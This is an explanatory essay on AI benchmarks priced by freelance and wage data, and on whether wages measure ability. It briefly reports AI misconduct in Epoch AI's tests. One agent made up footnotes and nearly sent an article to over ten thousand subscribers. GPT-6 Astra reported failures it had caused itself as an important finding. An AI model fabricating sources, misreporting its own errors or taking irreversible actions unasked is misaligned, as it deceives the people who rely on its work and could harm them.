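OpenAI released *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance software jobs, in February 2025. Its 1,488 tasks come from jobs that Expensify, a maker of expense-reporting software, had posted on Upwork. The payouts add up to $1 million and range from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. Expensify raised its offer when nobody proposed an acceptable solution, so the price partly reflects how hard skilled people found the job.

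In about half the tasks, a model writes code, and automated tests check it by going through the steps a user would take in the app. In the rest, the model acts as a manager choosing between freelancers' proposals, and it succeeds if it picks the one the original manager picked. The model earns the full payout if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The full payout is generous for the management tasks, because Expensify paid that money for code, not for choosing a proposal. These tasks account for more than half of the $1 million, so much of the total is closer to an assigned value than a price paid for the work.

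The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned $208,050 of the $500,800 available in the public part of the benchmark, or 42%. It solved only 26% of the coding tasks there.

Dividing dollars earned by total payouts gives the weighted score S, with each job weighted by its share of the payouts. A few expensive jobs can dominate this score. If a client posts 19 bug fixes at $250 each and one new feature at $15,250, the feature accounts for about 76% of the $20,000 total.

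| System | Share of jobs | Dollars earned | Share of payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every bug fix but not the feature | 95% | $4,750 | 24% |
| Builds the feature but fixes no bugs | 5% | $15,250 | 76% |

Whether the feature passes or fails changes the score by 76 percentage points. The real benchmark has far more jobs, but its $32,000 feature still counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes.

### The Remote Labor Index

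The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects, together valued at over $140,000 and representing more than 6,000 hours of work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wanted five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds and supplied only a few images.

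Freelancers reported these prices themselves, and some gave what they would charge to recreate the work rather than what a client had paid. The 358 recruited freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over an average of 2,341 hours, or roughly $10 an hour. The prices in the index work out at about $22 an hour. The freelancers may have submitted their better-paid work, or some may have reported generous prices.

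The headline result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Every project counts equally, whatever its price. Mazeika and colleagues report dollars earned separately. Manus, the best AI agent at launch, had an automation rate of 2.5% but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, $1,180 compared with $858. The most expensive project is priced at $22,500, so an agent that completed only that project would have earned 13 times as much as Manus.

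A further measure, "autoflation", takes account of what the AI costs:

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(h_i, a_i)}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Here h is the professional's price for project i, and a is the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI version, or infinity if there is none. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI system completes the first for $20 and the second for $250. Its automation rate is 67%, but autoflation is 8%, because a client would use the system only for the first project and save $80 out of $1,000. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work.

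### Human and automated judges

Three people compare each AI submission with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. They do not use a detailed checklist, because a design can meet every item on a list and still look amateurish. They allow the AI minor flaws if the professional's work has similar ones. In 2025 many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

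The graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the work failed, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of it would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They reviewed every success, and when two of them rejudged work from 50 random projects, they found nothing that the graders had wrongly rejected. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

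Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says researchers tuned the judge on older models until its overall acceptance rate roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, 2.9 times the human rate of 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's work, 2.3 times the human rate of 8.33%.

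One submission by GPT-5.5 suggests why. A client wanted a bathroom redesign with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which AI agents still do badly.

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is still useful for comparing them.

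### From 2.5% to above 20%

| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (summer 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

The last three results come from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, and the others from the Center for AI Safety. The top two agents' results differ by only one project.

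Many reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, including the July issue of the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes, so if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240, so its graders probably evaluated the missing projects later.

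Part of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. In 2025, sessions were limited to one hour by default, and agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. By summer 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, with an added tool for operating graphical software. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

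The set-up cannot fully explain the differences in scores, though. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the researchers had already installed more software and extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4%. Fable 5 also scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same general set-up, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more for the same amount of text.

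A $150 budget is high relative to the projects' median price of $200. If Fable 5 spent the full budget every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in fees, more than the $633 that professionals charged on average. The actual cost is probably lower, since the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that agents would not often exhaust. But the automation rate alone does not show that using the AI would save money.

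### Prices based on expert hours and estimates

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *$OneMillion-Bench*, present 400 expert-written tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. According to *JobBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that professionals would like to delegate, Yang and colleagues price each task by multiplying a senior expert's hours by a market wage. These prices are imputed, like GDPval's, whereas SWE-Lancer uses what clients paid. Imputing prices lets designers price work that no freelancer has sold. The price depends on whose time they use, because a senior lawyer earns more per hour than a junior one but may need fewer hours.

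*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* mixes the two kinds of price. For about 20 of its 100 office tasks, people who do such work set a price based on similar jobs they had outsourced online. Three experts estimated a price for each of the other tasks. If the highest or lowest estimate was much further from the middle one than the other was, the researchers dropped it and averaged the remaining two. Estimates of $4, $5 and $9, for example, give a price of $4.50. This rule limits the effect of a careless guess, but it would also discard the estimate of the only expert who noticed that a task was hard.

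Weighting tasks by these prices changes which model ranks first. GLM-5.2 has the highest unweighted average score of the models, 17.91 compared with 17.51 for Qwen3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba. With the weighting, Qwen3.7-Plus leads 106.50 to 93.51. The best human attempts scored 27.79 without the weighting and 144.61 with it.

The source of the prices has an even larger effect on the value of an hour's work.

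| Benchmark | Source of prices | Average price | Average hours | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (public tasks) | Hours times US median wages | $398 | 9.49 | $42 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' reports | $633 | 28.9 | $22 |
| *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* | Outsourcing prices and expert estimates, in Chinese yuan | $6.86 | 2.32 | $3 |

Some of the gap reflects skill, since GDPval's tasks come from experienced professionals and *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*'s would suit an intern. But skill alone is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference, so workers' locations probably matter too. If someone combined the three benchmarks and weighted tasks by price, the office tasks would barely count. Low human pay also makes AI look less economical. GLM-5.2 costs $1.48 per office task, which is little by American standards but 22% of the human price for the same work.

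### Whether freelance work represents paid work

Freelance projects suit a benchmark because they come with a brief, a price and a finished product. Scale AI says it chose them for the Remote Labor Index because they show most clearly what agents can do on their own. The projects are real work, and their average length matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But because OEWS excludes the self-employed, the index is useful for a wage-weighted score only to the extent that employees do similar work.

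The choice of projects makes the index easier for machines in some ways. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting to see results, which excluded tutoring, project management and search-engine marketing. Every brief also had to contain all the information needed, though an employee's instructions often leave some out. Brand and Burnham consider such briefs fairly realistic for freelancing but conclude that high scores on such benchmarks would show that people could delegate more tasks, not that AI could replace whole jobs.

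Other choices make the index harder. The researchers excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. If such writing made up a fifth of freelance work and AI could do all of it, adding it would raise Fable 5's rate from 15.8% to about 33%. Graders also had to be able to view or hear the work in a web browser, which favoured video, 3D design, architecture and music over back-end programming. Models are generally weaker at visual and audio work than at text, and programs that many professionals use, such as Photoshop, do not run on the agents' Linux computers. (Longer projects, however, were not harder for the agents.)

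The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The market has also changed since the freelancers did the work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, finds that clients are asking for new combinations of skills and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects.

The choice of work can matter far more than how it is priced. In early 2026 GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks, most of which involve research and writing, but had an automation rate of only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests used different settings and tools, which may account for some of the gap. Neither test measures how a model would do as an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

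## Whether doing the tasks amounts to doing the work

Every task-based score rests on the assumption that a job is the sum of its tasks. If that is right, a system that does tasks worth 60% of wages does 60% of the work. The weighted score S, for example, adds up results on separate tasks and has no term for how the tasks fit together.

Sometimes the assumption is close to true. Suppose ten clerks each spend 60% of the week typing letters and 40% answering the phone. If a machine takes over the typing, four clerks can answer all the calls, so the machine has done the work of six. This works because a clerk can answer a call without having typed any of the letters. In much professional work, the tasks are harder to separate.

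### Errors build up along a chain of tasks

Suppose an analyst's report takes 20 steps, each relying on the one before, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. Scored step by step, S is 0.95. But the report is right only if all 20 steps are right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability of that is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To get 95% of reports right, the system would have to succeed at each step about 99.74% of the time, which means cutting its error rate roughly twentyfold. Checking helps a lot, since a system that caught and fixed half its errors would get about 60% of reports right.

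The share of reports that are correct also depends on where the errors fall. When each step succeeds 95% of the time, that share could be as high as 95% if the errors all fall in the same few reports, or as low as 0% if they are spread so that every report contains one. Only a test of whole reports can narrow that range.

The evidence that errors build up in this way is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that agents' success at software work fell sharply as the number of steps rose, but longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were no harder. The Center for AI Safety notes that models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but can finish in minutes digital art or code that would take a person hours. How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many chances a machine has to make a mistake.

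AI research is a clearer case in which models can do parts of the work but not yet the whole. Models can already write research software, create datasets and improve a system's score on a fixed measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of a complete project, in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results cover a single technique, so other projects might turn out differently.

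### Someone has to find out what the job is

Suppose a system writes an acceptable tax memo 90% of the time when someone gives it the right records and the right question, but finds both by itself only 60% of the time. If it never succeeds without them, its success rate working alone is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The system would score 90% on a test that supplies both.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client who asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, three years after she moved out. She hadn't asked about this, but a client whose sale might be delayed needs to know the deadline.

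The information an employee needs is also scattered. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the AI data company Mercor, says that people don't get "all the context in one place" but work across Slack, Google Drive and other tools (quoted in Data Phoenix, *A new benchmark backed by Mercor shows AI agents struggle*). *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that the materials a worker is given change the job. Assessing a grant application from a prepared dossier is different work from searching an archive for the evidence, because whoever prepared the dossier has already decided what is relevant.

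Employees also remember last month's assignment, while most benchmarks start each task from scratch. One exception is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which links professional assignments so that an agent can use what it learned in earlier ones.

### Someone has to answer for the result

Suppose an engineer spends three hours drafting a safety report and one hour checking it before signing. If a system takes over the drafting, the engineer has to find out where the report's numbers came from, and the check might take two and a half hours. The total time would then fall from four hours to two and a half, a saving of 37.5%. A score with fixed weights based on the original times would credit the system with 75% of the work, because it can't reflect that automating the drafting made the checking longer.

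Hua and colleagues argue that work is complete only when the next person can inspect it and use it. For example, a reviewer can't verify a figure that comes without a source, even if it is accurate. They found that benchmarks often check for less than this. In one task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six automated tests check things like whether the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, work that altered the source data could still pass every test.

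Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested whether agents could do his job. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), one agent made up the footnotes while copying an article to the organisation's newsletter. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

The law may require a licensed engineer to sign a report, however good it is. A definition of capability can leave out that requirement, just as Grace's surveys left out whether a machine would be accepted as a juror. But if a careful engineer would have good reason to check the machine's report, the need for checking counts against the machine.

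### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In a February 2026 experiment, Ho tested agents on three tasks: rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty settings, writing an article about forecasting data, and publishing a finished article on two websites. The agents failed all three. Ho gave the article-writing model two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in total, and still thought it would be easier to start again.

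Epoch AI then expanded the experiment into its Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October tests in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of the organisation's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

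The graders used a rubric listing the requirements that Epoch AI would expect an employee's work to meet. If a model's work met all of them, the organisation could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

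A model can meet most of the requirements and still complete very few tasks. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. Some requirements also matter far more than others. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A report with an error like that does more harm than good to a reader who trusts it, however many other requirements it meets.

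The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Even with many of Epoch AI's graphics as examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer given the same task made a simple one.

In the November tests, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. No model met the standard for an employee.

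These tests come closer to employment than most benchmarks, but they cover a few tasks at one small organisation, whose staff also set the standard. The ban on help makes the tests stricter than real employment, since Epoch AI's own writers get comments on their drafts. The choice of tasks also lowers the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they had kept it as a twelfth task with a full score and weighted all tasks equally, the average would have risen from 65% to about 68% and, more importantly, the model would have finished one task instead of none.

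### Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents

Two larger benchmarks aim for realistic professional tasks without relying on an employer's judgement. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Its 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields of mainly digital work, based on the US government's classification of occupations. About a fifth of the tasks were still awaiting final checks when the paper appeared. Only 150 of the tasks are public, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

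An agent works on a remote computer that has the software a professional would use. When it finishes, a program compares its files with the expert's reference work or checks them against a rubric, without a human judge. The benchmark can therefore include only tasks that a program can grade. Sun and colleagues reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because there is no objective way to check the result, but they accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the two versions. This rule keeps the grading reliable, but it excludes much of the work of deciding what to make.

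In the June 2026 results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed fewer than half the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest. All the agents together averaged below 1% in the hardest tier. Codex running GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work. Several stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

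APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each takes an expert about two hours on average. In one task, the agent has to work out whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. It gets a file system that also contains material about another client and other countries' laws, so part of the job is to find the relevant documents. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer rather than a file, and an AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts.

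Scores have risen quickly. The best model scored about 24% at launch in January 2026 and 30% in February. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. Mercor had since revised the tasks, so the earlier and later scores may not be strictly comparable. Brand and Burnham also note that all 480 original tasks were public. Mercor's results on another public benchmark, the web-research test BrowseComp, give some reason for caution, since Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original questions but 73.0% on a version with new ones. Either the models had an advantage on the public questions or the new ones are harder.

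### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark | Unit of work | Who specifies it | Pass standard | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office task, about a day | Professionals, in a detailed request | Graders rate it at least as good as a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Office task, about 2 hours | Professionals; the agent must find the relevant files | AI judge checks it against a list of facts | 75.5% (September 2026) |
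| Epoch Automation Reports | Task from one organisation's regular work | Staff, with a new employee's context | Meets every requirement for an employee's work | 65% of requirements (October 2026); no model met the full standard in November |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project, 29 hours on average | A client, in a complete brief | Graders think a client would accept it as at least equal to the professional's work | 21.3% (autumn 2026) |
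| Agents' Last Exam | Past project, often days or weeks | Experts, with a checkable result | Program or rubric checks the finished files | Under 50% in the easiest tier, under 10% in the hardest (June 2026) |

The models' different ages can't explain this spread, because a single model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 68.6% on APEX-Agents, met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements and completed 17.9% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

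The percentages differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's 65% is a share of requirements, while the Remote Labor Index counts whole projects. If Epoch AI reported only the share of tasks completed to an employee's standard, its figure would be close to zero. The kind of output also matters, since models handle text better than video. A judge grading from a list of facts will also overlook faults in layout or tone that a client would notice.

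Designers also choose tasks with different aims, and their choices affect the scores. Suppose a system can do 60 of the 100 tasks in an occupation. A designer who picks tasks at random will report a score of about 60%. A designer who wants the test to stay difficult might discard 50 of the 60 tasks the system can do. The same system would then succeed on 10 of the remaining 50 tasks and score 20%. Several of these benchmarks reflect similar choices. Mercor used language models to make some tasks harder, the Remote Labor Index left out writing that AI could already do, and Epoch AI dropped its chart-making task.

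The designers can all fairly claim to measure valuable work, because somebody would pay for each of these tasks. But none of them drew a random sample of paid work. Even GDPval covered only 47.8% of work activities, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*. Anyone who uses these results as the success rates in S must first decide whether a success means a correct fact, an acceptable file or a finished project.

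### The case for partial automation

Someone might reply that we shouldn't look for whole jobs, because AI can change the economy without doing all of any job. Suppose AI does the work that used to fill 60% of the hours in every job, and checking that work takes 10% of the original hours. Each worker then needs half as much time for the same output, and could produce twice as much if customers want it, even though no job has been fully automated. Brand and Burnham expect that if models master the current benchmarks, other professionals will spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

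The reply is right about the economics, though the remaining human work limits the gain. If AI did its 60% instantly and needed no checking, output per worker could rise to at most 2.5 times its old level, because people would still do the other 40%. Ho expects that 40% to keep changing. If AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, for example, the hard part of the job would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks AI will eventually overcome such obstacles, but forecasts that reduce a job to one of its tasks will usually be too early.

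Partial automation therefore supports defining advanced AI by its effects, as Karnofsky did with transformative AI, though doubling output once would still fall well short of an industrial revolution. Partial automation also fits definitions that refer only to tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", and thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. He acknowledges that it leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

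It gives much less support to the claim that a system meets OpenAI's definition. The Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", and in the example every hour of the machine's work depends on a person who decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result. A drop-in remote worker would have to make those decisions too.

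## What a wage measures

Even if testers agreed on what counts as doing each job, a wage-weighted score would depend on what the jobs pay. The argument for treating such a score as a measure of ability is that employers pay roughly what one more worker adds to their output, and that work that adds more requires more ability. If both premises are true, a system that can do highly paid work has more ability than one that can do only low-paid work.

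### What one more worker adds

Economists call the value that one more worker adds the marginal product. Suppose another baker would bring a bakery an extra $200 a day after the cost of flour and power. The owner gains by hiring at any wage below $200, and so does the bakery across the street, so competition pushes bakers' pay up towards $200. (Licensing, unions and employers' bargaining power can all move pay away from that level.)

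It is hard to measure how closely pay follows marginal product. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, cite a randomised experiment with management consultants whose results are consistent with consultants earning about what they contribute. Economists disagree about chief executives. Some attribute their pay to competition for talent, while others argue that executives shift money from shareholders to themselves without a matching contribution. If the second view held for managers in general, their excess pay would come to 7.7% of all US income, more than half of what managers earned in 2005. Lockwood and colleagues doubt that the view extends that far, because most managers work far below the top. The dispute matters for a wage-weighted score because managers earn 15% of US wages.

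Even where pay equals marginal product, it can be a poor guide to the value of a whole activity. In 1776, Adam Smith described the puzzle that water, which keeps people alive, costs far less than diamonds, which are mostly ornaments. Economists resolved it a century later by distinguishing the total value of water from the value of one more litre. People need the first few litres to live, but those with running water use the last ones for things like washing the car, and the price reflects the value of those last litres. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to someone who will pay a lot for it.

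Sanitation is like water. An invented town has five sanitation workers and five consultants, and each additional worker adds less than the one before.

| | Value added by sanitation worker | Value added by consultant |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000,000 | $130,000 |
| Second | $500,000 | $120,000 |
| Third | $150,000 | $110,000 |
| Fourth | $80,000 | $105,000 |
| Fifth | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total value | $2,780,000 | $565,000 |
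| Wage bill | $250,000 | $500,000 |

The first sanitation worker prevents cholera, and the fifth lets the town empty the bins twice a week instead of once. Any of the five could work any route, so none can ask for more than the fifth adds, and they all earn $50,000. Sanitation is worth almost five times as much to the town as consulting but has only half the weight. Likewise, a country without farmers would starve, but where the shops are full, one more farm worker adds only a little food and so earns little.

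If one sanitation worker moves away, the other four can each ask for $80,000. Sanitation's total wages then rise to $320,000 and its weight rises from 33% to 39%, though the work is no harder. Weighting by total value would not measure ability either, because the first and fifth workers add different amounts of value while doing the same job.

### Danger, hours, training and scarcity

The second premise fails when something other than ability makes workers expensive. If a job is dangerous, fewer people will take it at any given wage. Employers have to offer higher pay, and they hire only where a worker adds at least that much value. Pay and marginal product both rise, but the job requires no more skill.

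A compensating differential is extra pay that makes up for a job's drawbacks. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces the idea back to Smith. In *Labor & Personnel Economics*, Neri gives a typical estimate that an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal injury goes with about $7,600 more in annual pay, in 2007 dollars. A thousand workers who accepted that risk would together earn $7.6 million more a year, and on average one more of them would die.

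Power-line workers handle high voltage, often at great heights, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their median pay in May 2024 at $92,560. Electricians, who also typically need only a high-school diploma to start training, had a median of $62,350. Some of the $30,000 gap is probably pay for danger, though differences in skill may account for part of it.

Economists have trouble separating pay for danger from the rest of a wage. Lawyers and professors have safer jobs than miners and also earn more, so a simple comparison suggests that danger lowers pay. One likely reason is that people who can command high pay take part of it as safety. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, explains that following the same workers over time reduced the bias from unmeasured skill but revealed other biases. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage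 Differentials*, point out that some jobs are also better than others overall. When a worker moves to a job that is both safer and better paid, it looks as if workers give up no pay for safety. A 1980 review found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". Nobody can therefore correct wage weights by subtracting a reliable danger premium from each occupation's pay.

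The official wage data are inconsistent about which drawbacks of a job they cover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes hazard pay in OEWS but leaves out extra pay for night shifts. A wage-weighted score therefore counts hazard pay but not night-shift pay toward a machine's total, although a machine needs neither.

Training raises pay too. If a qualification costs $120,000 in fees and lost earnings, the job has to pay about $3,000 a year more over a 40-year career to cover that cost, before interest. This part of pay partly reflects ability, because difficult skills usually take longer to learn. But a developer can train a system once and copy it, so the human cost of training is a poor guide to what a machine has achieved.

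Scarcity can also raise pay for a skill that isn't difficult. Children in Reykjavik speak Icelandic, and nobody there is paid just for speaking it, but a Texas company with one Icelandic customer might pay well for the same ability.

Two real occupations of similar size show how these influences combine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Elevator and Escalator Installers and Repairers* and *Zoologists and Wildlife Biologists* describe the work, and Wagedex's *Elevator and Escalator Installers and Repairers Salary* gives the installers' median pay for 2025.

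| | Elevator installers and repairers | Zoologists and wildlife biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay, May 2025 | $109,910 | $76,780 |
| Jobs in 2025 | 23,790 | 19,500 |
| Usual preparation | High-school diploma and a four-year paid apprenticeship | Bachelor's degree, with a master's for higher posts and a PhD to lead research |
| Hazards | Falls, electric shocks, loads of up to 200 pounds | Wild animals, rough terrain, extreme temperatures |
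| Hours | Sometimes on call 24 hours a day | Often irregular during fieldwork |

The installers earn 43% more than the zoologists and wildlife biologists. Danger alone is unlikely to explain this, because zoologists and wildlife biologists have one of the highest rates of injury and illness of any occupation. The cost of training should raise the zoologists' pay instead, since they spend years at university while apprentice installers start on about half of full pay. On-call work probably raises the installers' pay, and most states require them to have a licence. Two-thirds of the zoologists work for government, where budgets limit hiring, and many people will accept less money to work with animals.

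Elevator repair is skilled work that involves diagnosing faults in electronics, hydraulics and computerised controls. It is not obvious which of the two jobs demands more ability. But public budgets and a fondness for animals both affect the 43% wage gap, and neither has anything to do with how hard the work is.

### Market pay and value to society

A wage also leaves out the work's effects on people other than the employer and the worker. A scientist who discovers a treatment helps patients who never pay the scientist, while a trader may profit mainly at other traders' expense. Lockwood and colleagues collected estimates of these spillovers for 11 skilled professions in the United States. The last column below shows each profession's income plus its spillover, divided by its income.

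| Profession | Share of all income, 2005 | Spillover as a share of all income | Value to society per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | $10.28 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | $3.28 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | $1.15 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | $0.90 |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | $0.67 |

Finance counts for more than twice as much as research when weighted by pay, but less than a sixth as much when weighted by these estimates of social value.

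The teaching estimate starts from evidence that a year of schooling raises earnings by about 10.5%. Teachers receive 3.2% of all income, so the remaining 7.3% goes to other people. For finance, the spillover is how much more investors pay for funds that try to beat the market than for funds that track it. Lockwood and colleagues count all of this as waste, because stock and bond prices have become no better at predicting companies' earnings since 1960.

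The research figure is the largest and the least certain. It is based on what people would pay for the longer lives that medical research has made possible. A much narrower method, which counts only how universities benefit nearby companies, gives a spillover of 2.7% instead of 16.7%. This lowers the value of research from $10.28 to $2.50 per dollar of pay, which is still well above the figure for finance.

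Lockwood and colleagues call their estimates "highly uncertain extrapolations". They also set the spillovers from medicine, the arts, sales and real estate to zero because they found no usable estimates. Most of the figures are averages over a whole profession, but one more researcher probably adds less than the average researcher does.

80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017) converts a later draft's estimates into spillovers per job, which range from about +$950,000 a year in research to −$104,000 in finance. The careers charity warns against taking these numbers literally. It suspects that most of the true spillovers are closer to zero, but expects a more careful study to rank the professions similarly. That ranking alone casts doubt on wages as a measure of social value, even if nobody knows the right weights.

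### Work without a wage

Some work has no wage. In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the economist Pigou observed that if a man marries his housekeeper, national income falls because he no longer pays her, though she may cook the same meals and clean the same rooms as before. Similarly, when Britain began paying members of Parliament for work they had previously done unpaid, national income rose by about £250,000.

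GDP leaves out unpaid housework and care, though it includes food that farmers grow and eat themselves. Weights based on OEWS leave out even more. The survey excludes private households, so the paid work of a housekeeper employed directly by a household has no weight.

The US government estimates the value of this missing work separately. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*, unpaid household work made up 16% of GDP in 2024 when GDP is extended to include it, and 30% of consumption extended the same way. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, describes the method, which treats each household as a firm that sells services to itself at market prices. It counts only tasks that someone outside the household could do, such as cooking for the family but not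 watching television. The hours come from a national survey of how people spend their time.

In Bridgman's accounts, the work was worth about $5.6 trillion in 2024, around half the size of the national wage bill. Cooking accounts for 24% of that, housework for 19% and childcare for 12%. If unpaid work had a weight equal to this value, it would make up roughly a third of the enlarged total. (The true share would be slightly lower, because the $5.6 trillion includes the use of cars and appliances.)

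Pricing unpaid work this way includes it in the weights but also carries over any distortions in market pay. Preschool teachers earn an average of $43,030 a year and elementary school teachers $72,650. At these rates, an hour a parent spends teaching a four-year-old would be worth about 60% as much as an hour spent teaching a seven-year-old.

### How far pay tracks skill

Even so, people who score higher on skills tests do earn more. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2013) used an international survey that tested adults' skills and recorded their pay. Among prime-age workers, a numeracy score one standard deviation higher went with 18% higher pay on average. (One standard deviation is roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the top sixth.) The result held when the researchers used other measures of skill and earnings.

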